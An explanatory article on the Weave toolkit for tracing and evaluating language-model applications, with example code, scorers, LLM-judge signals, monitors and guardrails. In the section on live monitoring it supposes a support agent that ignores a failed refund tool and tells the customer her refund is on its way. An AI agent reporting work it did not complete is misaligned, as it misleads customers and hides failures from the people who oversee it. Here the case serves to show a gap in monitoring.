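# Weave, the Weights &amp; Biases toolkit for tracing and evaluating applications built on language models

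## What Weave is and how it changed from 2023 to 2026

Weave is a software toolkit for building applications on large language models, the kind of program that powers a chatbot. It is made by Weights & Biases, a San Francisco company that makes tools for AI developers. CoreWeave, a cloud provider that rents out computing power for AI, has owned the company since 2025. Once a developer has added Weave to an application, it records the text sent to the model in each request, what came back, which functions ran in between and how long they took. The developer can then score those records with ordinary code or another language model. In July 2025 Weights & Biases said customers were using Weave to build applications such as code generation, research analysis and customer support. Since then the company has increasingly aimed Weave at agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions,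 such as calling tools, over several steps.

In 2023, the name Weave referred to something quite different from the present product. By late 2026, CoreWeave was selling a product with a similar description under a different name.

### Why applications built on language models are hard to test

A conventional function is fairly easy to check. One that adds sales tax, for example, will give the same total for the same price every time. A unit test, which is code that calls the function with a known input and fails if the output is wrong, therefore needs to run only once for each version of the code.

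A language model normally picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get a good answer now and a bad one an hour later. This makes a few passing tests weak evidence that a fault is absent. If an application mishandles a certain request one time in ten, a single test of that request will pass 90% of the time, and five tests in a row will all pass about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

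It is also hard to choose which requests to test, because users can type anything. Weights & Biases conceded in its 2024 launch article, *Weave*, that the range of possible inputs is far too large to cover in full. The right answer is not always clear either. Two summaries of a report can both be accurate while one is twice as long as any reader wants, and comparing them with a stored "correct" text will not show which is better. Weights & Biases later acknowledged that scores from language models need to be supplemented with human feedback, especially on qualities such as style and tone.

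In Weave, tracing means recording each step an application takes, and a trace is the full tree of steps that follow from one request. An evaluation runs the application over a fixed dataset and scores every output. A scorer is a function or class that takes an output and returns one or more measurements of it. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade an application's output.

Weights & Biases started with software for tracking experiments in model training. Teams usually train a neural network many times with different settings, and the software logs the settings and results of each run so that they can compare them. By April 2024, the company counted more than 30 developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) and 1,000 companies among its users (Weights & Biases, 2024).

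### Two toolkits with one name

The first version of Weave appeared on 7 June 2023 at Fully Connected, the company's first in-person conference. Weights & Biases (2023) presented it as a visual, interactive toolkit for building data and machine-learning apps. Users worked mainly in a notebook, a document that mixes runnable code with its results, and combined ready-made components to explore a dataset and share their findings. VentureBeat reported that the company was releasing Weave as open-source software and had also added it to its platform, where enterprise customers could use it to build visualizations.

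A second product, Production Monitoring, came out on the same day. It logged data from models in live use so that a team could trace a drop in quality to its cause. Judging by its purpose, it looks like the closer predecessor of today's Weave.

On 18 April 2024, at the next Fully Connected conference, Weights & Biases announced Weave again, this time as a "lightweight toolkit" for software developers who wanted to release applications built on language models. It had two components, Traces and Evaluations. The company had so far served specialists who train models, and it now wanted to reach the much larger group who only use them.

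In an undated notice in the code repository, Weights & Biases says it has paused its earlier work on the "Weave engine" and "Weave boards" to concentrate on tracing and evaluations. The notice was still there in November 2026, along with a remark that the codebase contains a large amount of code for the engine and boards.

Weights & Biases argued for the new toolkit on the premise that developers see only a model's inputs and outputs, and so should work like experimenters. It advised them to log everything, since the data is expensive to produce and will later supply test cases, and to try many prompts and settings. It also advised evaluating each version against a growing suite of tests, because otherwise nobody knows whether a change helped. The company pointed out that model builders already work in much this way, and compared evaluations to the unit tests of traditional software.

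Comparing evaluations to unit tests is useful up to a point. The Weights & Biases launch article gave the example of a function that prompts OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for the name of the first person in a text, and evaluated it on three texts. One was about Neil Armstrong, another listed Kara, Frank and Shaun, and the third mentioned only two cats, Jimbob and Zelda, so the correct answer was no name. The model treated the cats as people. A unit test could have caught that error too, and the example's scorer only checked whether the answers were equal, so it would have rejected "Kara." because of the full stop, even though the name was right.

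A failed unit test normally blocks a release, whereas an evaluation produces a score, say two out of three, and somebody has to decide whether that is good enough. The score also depends on which texts and which scorer the developer chose. Keith Townsend, an enterprise technology adviser, writes in The CTO Advisor's *CoreWeave's Second Trick* (2026) that in some of his own attempts to fine-tune models (to train an existing model further on new examples), the evaluation metrics went up while the model got worse. The advice to evaluate is sound, but the developer still has to choose what to measure, which is the hard part.

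Weights & Biases declared Weave generally available, meaning ready for ordinary customers, on 2 December 2024 at re:Invent, the annual conference of Amazon's cloud business AWS. It offered Weave both as a shared cloud service and as a separate installation on AWS for customers with sensitive data. Weights & Biases' *0.63.0* (2024), the release note for the separate installation, is dated 10 December.

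In eight months, the toolkit had grown to include ready-made scorers for common faults such as hallucination (when a model states things that are false or baseless) and support for LLM judges. Users could leave ratings and comments, and developers could rank evaluations on a leaderboard or try out prompts without writing code. Two features were unfinished: online evaluation, which scores live traffic, and guardrails, which check for harmful outputs and attacks on the prompt so that the application can step in. The company promised online evaluations and a preview of guardrails for the first quarter of 2025, although Weights & Biases' *W&B Weave newsletter* (2024) described both as already in preview that same week.

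### CoreWeave and the turn to agents

CoreWeave completed its purchase of Weights & Biases in May 2025, according to a company statement that TipRanks reproduced. CoreWeave mainly rented out graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models run, and was buying software to add to that business. At the first Fully Connected conference after the deal, Weave's online evaluations were still in preview. CoreWeave later said Weights & Biases had brought it agent and model iteration, evaluation, monitoring and inference (running a finished model to answer requests).

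A year later, on 28 May 2026, CoreWeave (2026) joined these parts together in what it called unified agentic AI capabilities, a closed loop between training a model and running it. An agent serves users on CoreWeave's inference service. Weave, which CoreWeave described as the observability layer, records what the agent does and reveals its failures. A managed service for reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results, then uses this experience to improve the model, and the agent runs on the new version.

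Techzine's *CoreWeave combines training and inference for more powerful AI agents* traced the observability layer directly to the acquisition. The figures CoreWeave gave at launch, training about 1.4 times faster and up to 40% cheaper, apply to the reinforcement-learning service and don't measure how well Weave finds failures.

Weights & Biases changed its sales argument in the same months. In 2024 it had urged developers to build up suites of evaluations much as they would unit tests. By June 2026, its product page *Observability and continuous improvement for production agents* warned that teams had tried to perfect agents offline, only to see them fail in production in ways "no offline eval could catch". The launch article had already admitted that nobody can test every input, but the company now centred its pitch on live traffic and on signals, which are preset LLM judges that tag live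 traces with a named problem. It gave evaluations a narrower role, which was to make sure that old faults did not return.

At the start of June 2026, the Weights & Biases documentation still described Weave's agent features, called "Weave for Agents", as a public preview that might change. They became generally available later that month, as Riley (2026) reported on 29 June in *CoreWeave debuts ARIA agent to automate AI research in Weights & Biases*. The same article covered the launch of ARIA, the AI Research and Iteration Agent, as a public preview. ARIA reads the records of a team's training experiments, looks for patterns and recommends what to try next. CoreWeave, which owns Weights & Biases, built ARIA with Weave, according to Fierce Network's *CoreWeave launches ARIA to boost AI-enabled research*.

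The agent features mostly add a different way of arranging the record. Weights & Biases' *View agent activity* describes a view in which each row is a whole conversation. The developer can open a conversation to read it turn by turn, see the arguments and result of each tool call, and check the cost. A separate tab lists spans, which are individual operations such as one request to a model or one use of a tool. For an agent that may take dozens of steps to answer a question, this arrangement is easier to follow than a list of function calls.

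The documentation index by Weights & Biases (2026) lists new guides from June for tracing Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, and one from August on evaluating agents over several turns.

### Forge, Agent Lens and the present status of Weave

On 30 September 2026 CoreWeave launched Forge, an environment that combines its tools for training, running and improving models. *CoreWeave Forge speeds up the AI improvement loop* (Faye, 2026) describes Forge's cycle as run, observe, curate, improve and evaluate. This is the same loop as in May, with more of the steps specified.

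Townsend saw Forge demonstrated at an event whose organiser had subsidised his travel. He found none of the individual capabilities particularly novel, but was interested in the attempt to remove the manual work between them. He had not tested whether it saved time. The CTO Advisor also observed that the loop scores what an agent does but does not control what the agent may do at the moment of a request. That is a little odd, given that Weights & Biases had offered guardrails as part of Weave since 2024.

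Weave did not appear in the product menu on CoreWeave's website in early October 2026, although Weights & Biases Models and ARIA were listed under Forge (CoreWeave, 2026). Under "Agent Development", the menu listed a preview called Agent Lens, described as "Observability that turns agent traces into fixes". *CoreWeave Forge* (Czuprynski, 2026), an account of a demonstration that month, reports CoreWeave's claim that Agent Lens also makes it easier for experts who do not write code to take part. Czuprynski gives the example of a machinist who knows that an agent has just told her to do something foolish.

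It is unclear whether Agent Lens renames Weave, replaces it or runs on top of it, and the menu entry is compatible with all three. Agent Lens may be a new name for Weave, since it does the same job. As recently as June, CoreWeave's *Agentic AI that paves the path to superintelligence* presented Weave, next to ARIA, as the tool for observing and improving agents. But Faye counts Agent Lens among Forge's new capabilities, and CoreWeave labelled it a preview three months after Weave's agent features had reached general availability. Neither point is decisive, because companies do rename products in stages and sometimes put a preview label on a new interface to an old system.

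Weights & Biases still publishes Weave under that name, and released version 0.54.1 of its Python package on 5 November 2026, five weeks after the launch of Forge. In May the repository described Weave as a toolkit for developing generative AI applications, but by November the package page described it as a toolkit for tracing and evaluating AI agents. A command for starting an agent session, which the documentation explained in June, now triggers a warning not to use it in new code.

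Developers can now use Weave in two ways. For several common agent frameworks, one line of set-up code is enough to record conversations, which appear under an Agents tab. The older method, which dates from the 2024 launch, is to mark individual functions as "ops". Weave versions these functions and records each time they run, and the records appear under a separate Calls tab. Weights & Biases recommends this method for evaluations, scorers and any use of a language model outside an agent's loop.

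## Testing a small function before release

The name-extraction function from the 2024 launch article is small enough that a reader can follow every record it leaves. Two parts of the original scorer are now out of date. A scorer today receives the application's answer through an argument called `output`, where Weights & Biases first wrote `prediction`. It also returns a dictionary, which is a set of named values, instead of a bare true or false. Both rules come from Weights & Biases' *Evaluations overview*. With those changes, a reworded prompt and a newer model, the whole test looks like this:

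```python
import asyncio
import weave
from openai import OpenAI

weave.init("your-team/first-names")

@weave.op
def extract_first_person_name(doc: str):
    prompt = f"Who is the first person named here? Reply with the name only.\n\n{doc}"
    reply = OpenAI().chat.completions.create(
        model="gpt-4o-mini",
        messages=[{"role": "user", "content": prompt}],
    )
    return reply.choices[0].message.content

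@weave.op
def score_match(expected, output):
    return {"match": expected == output}

rows = [
    {"expected": "Neil Armstrong",
     "doc": "The first person to land on the moon was Neil Armstrong."},
    {"expected": "Kara",
     "doc": "There were three of them: Kara, Frank, and Shaun"},
    {"expected": None,
     "doc": "There are two cats: Jimbob, and Zelda."},
]

evaluation = weave.Evaluation(dataset=rows, scorers=[score_match])
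asyncio.run(evaluation.evaluate(extract_first_person_name))
```

The line `@weave.op` turns the function below it into an op, and `weave.init` names the project that will hold the records. If the developer leaves out `weave.init`, the function still runs, but Weave records nothing.

### What Weave records when the function runs

If the developer first runs the function by itself on the sentence about Kara, Frank and Shaun, Weave creates a call, which is the record of that run. The call contains the input (`doc` and the sentence), the returned text, the start and end times and a status. If the request to OpenAI fails, the call also contains the error message and a stack trace, which lists the functions running at the time.

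Weave also stores the function's source code, including comments. According to Weights & Biases' *What information does Weave capture for a function?*, it collects the values of variables the function uses and the source of any ordinary functions it calls. A developer can therefore see which code produced an odd answer, even if they didn't save that code elsewhere. The prompt is part of the function here, so changing one word of it creates a new version of the op the next time the function runs. The drawback is that Weave records a customer's document word for word, unless the developer supplies a function that removes or alters what Weave logs.

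This single run produces two calls because Weave automatically records requests made through OpenAI's Python library. According to Weights & Biases, such a request appears underneath the op that made it. The upper call shows the input document and the name returned. The lower one shows the full prompt that the model received, which the developer usually needs when the answer is wrong. Each call has its own latency (the time between start and end), so the developer can easily tell whether a slow answer came from the model or from the surrounding code.

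Together the two calls form a trace. Each call records the IDs of its trace and the call above it, and Weave uses these to build the tree. Weights & Biases' *Call schema reference* lists a status for a call that succeeded although a call beneath it failed. This would happen if the function caught a failed request and retried it successfully. The user would get a normal answer, and only the trace would show the failure.

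When a program runs several functions in parallel, Weave shows the calls as separate traces by default, according to Weights & Biases' *Trace your code*. The developer has to use a special Weave class to keep them in one tree under the same parent.

A thread groups the traces from one session or conversation. If a user pasted three documents into a chat window one after another, and the developer gave all three runs the same thread identifier, Weave would show one thread with three turns. Weights & Biases' *Trace threads* describes a chatbot that runs six ops for every message. Three messages produce 18 calls, but the thread view counts three of them as turns and nests the other 15 inside those turns.

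### Scoring the three rows

When the evaluation starts, Weave passes each row of the dataset to the function, matching column names to argument names. The function takes `doc` but not `expected`, so it never receives the correct answer. Weave then runs the scorer on the row, passing the function's answer as `output` and the value from the `expected` column as `expected`.

If the scorer's argument names don't match the dataset's column names, the developer can write the scorer as a class and give it a `column_map`. If the correct answers are in a column called `correct_name`, the map would be `{"expected": "correct_name"}`. The developer can also have Weave reshape each row before passing it to the function. The scorer still gets the original row, which can confuse someone who renames a column this way and expects the new name to work in the scorer too.

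Suppose the model gets both human names right and names a cat in the last row:

| Text | Expected | Output | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | Neil Armstrong | Neil Armstrong | true |
| Three people | Kara | Kara | true |
| Two cats | no name | Jimbob | false |

According to Weights & Biases' *Scoring overview*, Weave summarises results across all rows by averaging numbers and giving the count and fraction of true values for true/false results, and it ignores everything else, including any written explanation that a scorer returns. The summary here would show a `true_count` of 2, a `true_fraction` of about 0.67 and the function's mean latency.

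The cat row would fail even if a little prompt engineering stopped the model from extracting the names of cats, as Weights & Biases suggested in 2024 that it should. The row expects `None`, Python's marker for the absence of a value, but the function returns whatever text the model wrote, and text never equals `None`. A model that correctly replied "None" or "There is no person here" would get the same score as one that replied "Jimbob". The developer has to tell the model what to write when there is no person, and then add a line of code that turns that reply into `None`. Until then, a score of 0.67 could come from a model that mistakes cats for people or from one that made no mistakes, and the developer can only tell which by looking at the individual row.

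Ready-made scorers need the same scrutiny. Weights & Biases' *Use builtin scorers* describes one that checks whether an output is valid JSON, a common text format for structured data. In its example, one of two requests asks for *invalid* JSON. The function being tested returns the same valid JSON both times, so it fails to fulfill that request but still scores two out of two, because the scorer checks only the format.

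Another example on that page uses OpenAI's moderation service to check for harmful content. The service flags one of two outputs, so the summary gives a fraction of 0.5 for "flagged", but it gives 1.0 for "violence". Apparently only the flagged output had a value for violence, so Weave calculated that fraction over one row. A reader who saw only the 1.0 would think both outputs were violent.

A team that wants a plain pass or fail, as with a unit test, can replace the default summary:

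```python
class AllMustMatch(weave.Scorer):
    @weave.op
    def score(self, expected, output):
        return {"match": expected == output}

    def summarize(self, score_rows):
        return {"all_match": all(r["match"] for r in score_rows)}
```

The scores for the rows are still true, true and false, but the summary is now false, so the team can use it to block the release. This rule works well for a short list of cases that must never go wrong, but it is far too strict for a long list. An application that handles each row correctly 99% of the time would pass a 100-row test only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). It is probably better to use this rule in a small evaluation of the essential cases and to score everything else as a fraction.

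### Comparing two versions

After fixing the function and rerunning the evaluation, the developer needs to know whether the fix explains the new score. Weave saves a new version of an op, dataset or stored prompt whenever it changes, and keeps the old version unchanged. The developer can therefore confirm that both runs used the same three rows and the same scorer, and that only the function changed.

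Both runs should refer to the same specific version of the dataset. Every stored object also has a label, `latest`, which Weights & Biases describes as pointing to the most recent version. If a colleague adds ten difficult rows between the two runs, `latest` will refer to three rows in the first run and 13 in the second, and the score may fall even though the function improved.

Weave has a Python class called `Model` that stores code together with settings that change often, such as the prompt. Changing either the code or a setting creates a new version, as Weights & Biases' *API Overview* explains, so the developer can compare the answers from different prompts. The launch article describes a similar arrangement and adds that, once the prompt is a setting, the developer can search for every call whose prompt contained a certain word.

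Weave treats some of its own code the same way. Weights & Biases' public page *Evaluation.summarize:v3* shows a stored version of the function that produces the summaries, including its source code. If a later release counted rows differently, a score could change even though the application had not, and a record like this would help someone find out why.

None of this covers the model itself, which runs on OpenAI's computers. Weave stores only the name "gpt-4o-mini", as part of the function's code. If OpenAI put a different model behind that name, the two runs would have identical code and data in Weave but could still get different answers. Providers return an identifier for the model they served, and Weights & Biases advises developers who trace agents to record it, mainly because Weave needs it to look up the price. A different identifier in the second run would be a clear warning that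 the comparison is unfair. A matching one is weaker evidence that the comparison is fair, because a provider could change the model without changing the identifier.

Versioning also doesn't control the randomness in the model's choice of words. Weave can run every row several times, through a setting called `trials`, and score each attempt separately. With three trials, the example's three texts would produce nine results, and a row that came out true, false, true would show that the function is unreliable on that text. Repeating the test would still give no information about documents that aren't in the dataset.

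### How far chance can move a score

Suppose the team now collects 100 documents and the function gets 80 of them right. Another 100 documents of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for a fraction *p* of *n* rows is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 72% to 88%, two standard errors either side of the score.

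Getting 83 right therefore does not show that a rival prompt is better. If the team had tested the two prompts on separate sets of 100 documents, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.5 points, almost twice the lead. The team would need roughly 1,300 documents per prompt for a three-point lead to reach two standard errors.

A Weave evaluation tests both prompts on the same documents, which makes the comparison more sensitive because the team can ignore every row on which the prompts agree. Even so, this result is weak evidence that the rival prompt is better. At best, the rival corrected three rows and spoiled none. If the two prompts were equally good and differed on three rows, all three would favor the rival one time in eight. If the rival corrected 13 rows and spoiled ten, the evidence is weaker still.

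For the original three rows, the formula gives a standard error of 27 points, though it is unreliable for so few rows. The score of 0.67 is therefore a very poor estimate of how often the function would succeed in use. The row with the cats was still worth including because it exposed a specific fault that the developer can fix.

Weave's default summary doesn't include a standard error. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a basic text-matching scorer that reports one next to the accuracy (UK AISI, *inspect_ai.scorer*). A Weave user can add the calculation to a custom summary in a line or two, and anyone who compares versions by their scores should do so.

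The standard error also assumes that the rows are a random sample of what users send, and they often aren't. Weights & Biases notes that test examples are often failure cases, which is sensible for stopping old faults from coming back. But a function that gets 80% of a set of past failures right might do much better on ordinary documents, and the 80% figure isn't enough to calculate how much better.

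### Recording an agent instead of a function

The name-extraction function makes only one request. For agents, Weights & Biases' *Trace your agents* describes a newer recording scheme with four levels. A conversation contains turns, each consisting of one user message and the agent's complete response. A turn contains calls to the model, each of which can lead to tool calls.

In the company's tutorial for custom agents, a small research agent that can search Wikipedia answers three questions. If the agent searches once for each question, every turn contains a model call that requests the search, the search, and a second model call that writes the answer. The turn is also a record, so there are four records per question and 12 for the conversation.

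Each turn of a conversation starts a new trace, and Weave groups the turns by a shared conversation identifier, much as a thread groups the traces of ops. The conversation has no record of its own to keep open, so parts of an agent can run in parallel or on different machines. If the developer's code starts a turn outside any conversation, Weave has no identifier to group it by.

A more important difference is that Weave normally takes an op's inputs and output directly from the running function. With a custom agent, the developer's code has to write the messages, tool results and token counts into the record (tokens are the pieces of text that providers charge for). The short example on the Python package page writes a sentence about who founded Anthropic into the trace, along with counts of 12 input tokens and nine output tokens, without contacting a model.

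That is harmless in a demonstration, but a mistake in real recording code could produce a trace that looks correct but shows something that never happened. In the documentation's weather example, the user asks about the weather in Tokyo, but the message recorded as the model's input leaves out Tokyo. Recorded costs can also be wrong. Anthropic reports cached tokens (text it has already processed and stored) separately from other input, so a developer who forgets to add them back may see a cost close to zero.

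The risk is smaller with the agent frameworks that Weave supports directly, because Weave fills in the record automatically. Even so, an agent's version is a field the developer can fill in, whereas Weave works out an op's version from the op's code.

Weights & Biases recommends agent tracing for agents and ops for other uses of a model, so the name-extraction function should remain an op. The company's *What is Weave?* explains that a developer can use both methods in one project, but that they produce separate traces. If an agent used the function as a tool, the developer might have to look in two places to follow a single request.

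## Scoring an agent's live traffic with LLM judges

Suppose an online shop has a support agent whose functions it has marked as ops. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and gives her order number. The agent asks which part is cracked. She tells it, and the agent asks for her order number. She replies in capitals that she has already given it, and the agent apologises and asks for it again. That last turn ran without an error and took two seconds, so its timing and token count look normal. Anyone who read the trace would spot the fault at once, but a busy shop can't pay people to read every trace.

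Signals automate the first review of traces. Weights & Biases now describes the version for ops as a previous approach and recommends a newer one for agents, but the older version shows more clearly how traces are tagged.

### From a trace to a tag

Weave offers 13 presets in two groups. Quality signals check successful traces for poor or unsafe output, and include Low-quality, User-frustration and Forgetful. Error signals sort failed traces by root cause, such as an infrastructure or application fault. The kettle trace succeeded, so it goes to the quality signals. It would have gone to the error signals if the shop's order database had timed out and ended the request.

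Weave then builds a prompt from the trace's metadata, its inputs and outputs, any exception details and the op's source code. It adds instructions for detecting a particular problem, and a model on CoreWeave's servers decides whether that problem is present. Weave combines active signals from the same group into one request, and the model returns a result for each. For the kettle trace, the result might be "User-frustration, Forgetful".

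With five active quality signals, the shop therefore needs one judge request per trace instead of five. But because the signals share a prompt, adding a sixth changes the prompt for the other five and could shift their rates even though the agent hasn't changed.

Weave stores the tags as feedback on the call and shows them in a column of the trace table. Hovering over a tag shows a confidence score and a written reason. In the documentation's example, a Low-quality tag has a confidence of 0.9. The judge model generates that number, so a team can't assume the tag has a 90% chance of being right without checking a batch of such tags by hand. The team can also filter traces by tag, graph the tags over time or set up Slack alerts.

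Weave scores only the root of each trace, the call at the top of the tree, so a judge can miss an agent's failed tool calls. Suppose a refund tool returns an error, but the agent ignores it and tells the customer that her refund is on its way. The root call still succeeds, and the reply is polite and on topic. The error is recorded in a lower call, which Weave doesn't score or include in the judge's prompt, so the judge would probably find nothing wrong. A developer could reduce this risk by including the tool results in the root op's output.

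The Forgetful signal has a similar weakness. If the shop's code passes only the newest message to the root op and stores the rest of the conversation elsewhere, the order number won't be in the prompt, and the judge will have only the customer's claim that she gave it. A trace also omits any reasoning that the agent's model doesn't output, so the judge can't consider it.

### Signals for agents

The newer signals score turns instead of root calls. In Weights & Biases' *Monitor your agents with signals*, a signal gives each turn either a rating from 0 to 1 or up to ten tags. The June 2026 documentation lists eight templates, which cover four subjects twice:

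| Subject | Rating | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| The user's mood | User Satisfaction | User Frustration |
| The user's intentions | User Good Intent | Malicious Intent (Jailbreaking) |
| Content unsuitable for work | Safe-for-Work | NSFW |
| The agent's answer | Response Quality | Low Quality Response |

Jailbreaking means manipulating a model into ignoring its rules. Unlike the older error signals, the eight templates don't sort failed requests by cause, and half of them are about the user. A customer may be angry about the kettle but happy with the agent, so a rise in User Frustration could come from faulty kettles.

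The main improvement is that a team can see and edit the judge's prompt. Placeholders in the prompt insert the messages and the agent's instructions. The team can also choose the judge model, score only the turns that involve a certain tool or agent, and score a fraction of the traffic to save money. By September, users could also select several presets and create them together with default settings.

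The editable prompt is useful because some templates are broad. Response Quality combines accuracy, completeness and relevance in one number, so a rating of 0.6 could mean an accurate but incomplete answer or a complete answer with a mistake. The shop would probably learn more from a tag showing whether the agent asked for information the customer had already given.

For a tag signal, the results table shows only the turns that matched at least one tag. Thirty frustrated turns could come from 300 scored turns or 30,000, so the team has to find the total number of turns Weave scored to calculate a rate.

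### Monitors and guardrails

If no preset covers a team's question about its ops, the team can write a custom monitor. For example, the shop might want to know whether the agent promises refunds that the shop's policy doesn't allow. The team writes the prompt, picks the judge model and the ops, sets a sampling rate and can filter the calls, according to Weights & Biases' *Set up custom monitors*. The application's code doesn't need to change. The judge can also score images and audio, so it could look at a photo of the crack. Custom monitors, like the older signals, are now part of the previous approach.

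The documentation's example is a function that takes a true statement and, about half the time, asks GPT-4.1 to write a false one based on it. A second OpenAI model, o3-mini, then judges whether the output is accurate and gives its reasoning. If the function also recorded when it had asked for a false statement, the developer could check the judge's verdicts against the known answers. But deliberate errors are probably easier to spot than an agent's accidental ones, so a good result would be at most weak evidence that the judge can catch errors in live traffic.

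Sampling saves money but misses some problems. If 1% of the shop's 10,000 daily requests go wrong and the monitor scores a tenth of all requests, it will score about ten of the bad ones and miss about 90. That is fine for estimating how common a problem is, but not for finding every affected customer.

An earlier version of the documentation, Weights & Biases' *Guardrails and Monitors*, had scorers running on the same machine as the application and suggested adjusting the sampling rate to the load. *Ship AI with confidence* says that when the company launched online evaluations, it moved scoring to its own infrastructure, where it adds no delay for users. It also recommends adding low-scoring traces to an evaluation dataset. The kettle conversation would make a good test case, but a dataset that grows only in this way will consist of faults the judge can already find.

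Signals and monitors leave the agent's reply unchanged. With a guardrail, the application waits for a score before deciding what to send. The example code in Weights & Biases' *Introducing Weave Guardrails* generates an answer, runs a toxicity scorer on it and returns a refusal if the answer fails. The shop could block a reply containing another customer's phone number in the same way. Weave stores these scores too, so a guardrail also serves as a monitor.

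Checking an answer before the customer sees it adds delay and requires some extra code. If the agent takes two seconds to answer and the check takes one, the customer waits three. Weights & Biases therefore recommends keeping the check simple, storing common results for reuse and loading any models in advance. A false alarm is also worse here than in a monitor, because the customer loses a good answer, while in a monitor it wastes a reviewer's time.

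A guardrail on an agent's final answer can't undo actions the agent has already taken. For example, blocking a message that announces a refund doesn't reverse the refund. To prevent the refund, the developer would have to put the check before the refund tool runs.

### Two ready-made judges

Weave's built-in `HallucinationFreeScorer` uses a language model to check whether an application's output contains anything that the supplied context doesn't support. In the example from Weights & Biases, the context for each answer is that a person, John or Pepe, likes various types of cheese, but the application answers that his favourite is cheddar. The scorer flags both answers as hallucinations. Despite the scorer's name, its result is called `has_hallucination`, so a fraction of 1.0 is the worst possible score.

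The scorer checks the answer only against the context. If the shop supplied last year's returns policy as context, an agent that repeated it would pass, and one that gave the current rule could fail. Developers can edit the scorer's prompt to change what counts as a hallucination.

`SummarizationScorer` returns a summary's entity density and a grade. Entity density is the number of different names, places and things in the summary divided by its number of words, so a 40-word summary with four entities has a density of 0.1. A language model picks out the entities, but the density doesn't measure whether they matter or whether the summary is right about them. A model also grades the summary as poor, ok or excellent, which Weave converts to 0, 0.5 or 1. Ten "ok" summaries therefore get the same average as five excellent and five poor ones.

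Weights & Biases says it calibrated its built-in scorers using OpenAI models such as GPT-4o. Developers can switch to another provider's model by changing one setting. After switching, they should recheck the scores against some hand-graded examples, since the new model may use a different threshold between "ok" and "excellent".

### What a flag means

Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose that 1% of the shop's traces have a certain problem, and that a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 traces:

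| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No problem | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 5.85% of traces, nearly six times the true rate of 1%, and only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, are right. Its verdict is correct on almost 95% of all traces, compared with 99% for a judge that never flagged anything.

The false alarms also make the graph rise less when the problem becomes more common. If the problem became twice as common, the share of flagged traces would rise only from 5.85% to 6.7%. A team watching the graph, or waiting for an alert at 10%, could easily miss the increase.

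The team can correct the estimate if it knows how often the judge is wrong. Suppose reviewers collect 100 traces with the problem and 1,000 without it, all labelled by hand, and the judge flags 90 of the first set and 50 of the second. This gives a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The true rate is then:

(flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%

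*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, recommends this kind of correction together with a confidence interval that reflects the limited number of labels. The interval is essential here because the judge might by chance have flagged 43 or 57 of the 1,000 good traces, and the formula would then have given 1.8% or 0.2%. When the false-alarm rate is several times the rate of the problem, a small error in the false-alarm rate causes a large relative error in the estimate of the problem's rate.

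When a problem is rare, checking the flagged traces takes much less work. If reviewers read 200 of the 585 flagged traces and find that 31 have the problem, then about 91 of the 585 have it. Dividing 91 by the judge's catch rate of 90% gives about 101 problems in 10,000 traces, which is again about 1%. The standard error is now only about 0.2 percentage points.

This method still depends on the catch rate, which is the hardest figure to get. Reviewers usually know about a bad trace because a customer complained or a judge flagged it, and a judge may well do better on those than on faults nobody noticed. To find missed faults without bias, someone has to read a random sample of unflagged traces, and in this example only about one in 940 of those has the problem.

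Weights & Biases calls the prompts behind the older signals "benchmarked", but its documentation doesn't give their catch rates or false-alarm rates. A single benchmark score wouldn't be enough, because it can depend on how common the problem is in the test set. One common measure, F1, combines the share of flags that are right with the share of problems caught. With the same error rates, the imaginary judge above would score 92% on a test set in which half the traces had the problem, but 26% on the shop's traffic.

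### How far judges agree with people

The case for LLM judges goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) tested judges more broadly, comparing 11 models with human annotations from 20 datasets. The models were reliable on some tasks and poor on others. Agreement varied with which quality was being judged, the human annotators' expertise and whether a person or a model had written the text.

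*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to a support agent. It compared how people and language models marked 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect. The models judged poorly on questions they could not answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people looked high. They did much better when given a correct answer written by a person. With such answers, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed more closely with the annotators than GPT-4o did when given answers written by a model.

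The judge models in that study are old by now, and current ones can answer far more questions. But even a current model can't reliably judge whether a refund promise is accurate unless its prompt includes the shop's returns policy. A team checking those promises should therefore give the judge the policy, just as it must give `HallucinationFreeScorer` context, instead of asking only a general question about quality.

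Judges can also favour answers from their own model or related ones. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues compared scores from nine LLM judges with expert human ratings on more than 5,000 pairs of prompts and answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of other models from the same family. Their method tries to separate this bias from real differences in quality, since a model's answers may deserve a high score. If the shop's agent runs on an OpenAI model, a judge from another company is the safer choice, particularly when the shop is comparing agents built on different models.

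Narrow yes/no questions avoid some of these difficulties. A reviewer can tell in seconds whether the agent asked twice for the same order number, so the team can measure the judge's errors with little effort and rewrite the prompt if there are too many. Two reviewers may never agree on whether an answer deserves 0.6 or 0.7. However, a yes/no question is still vague if it relies on a term like "low quality".

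Another option is a small model trained for one task. Weights & Biases released several with its guardrails, including a fluency scorer it trained itself and a toxicity scorer that uses Celadon, a model from PleIAs. It says it documented the training and evaluation of each in a separate report, so a developer can check how a scorer performed before relying on it. These models are fast enough to run while a customer waits. But a toxicity model can't judge whether a refund promise follows the shop's policy. For that, the shop would have to train its own model or go back to a general one with a good prompt.

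## Choosing Weave, LangSmith or another tool

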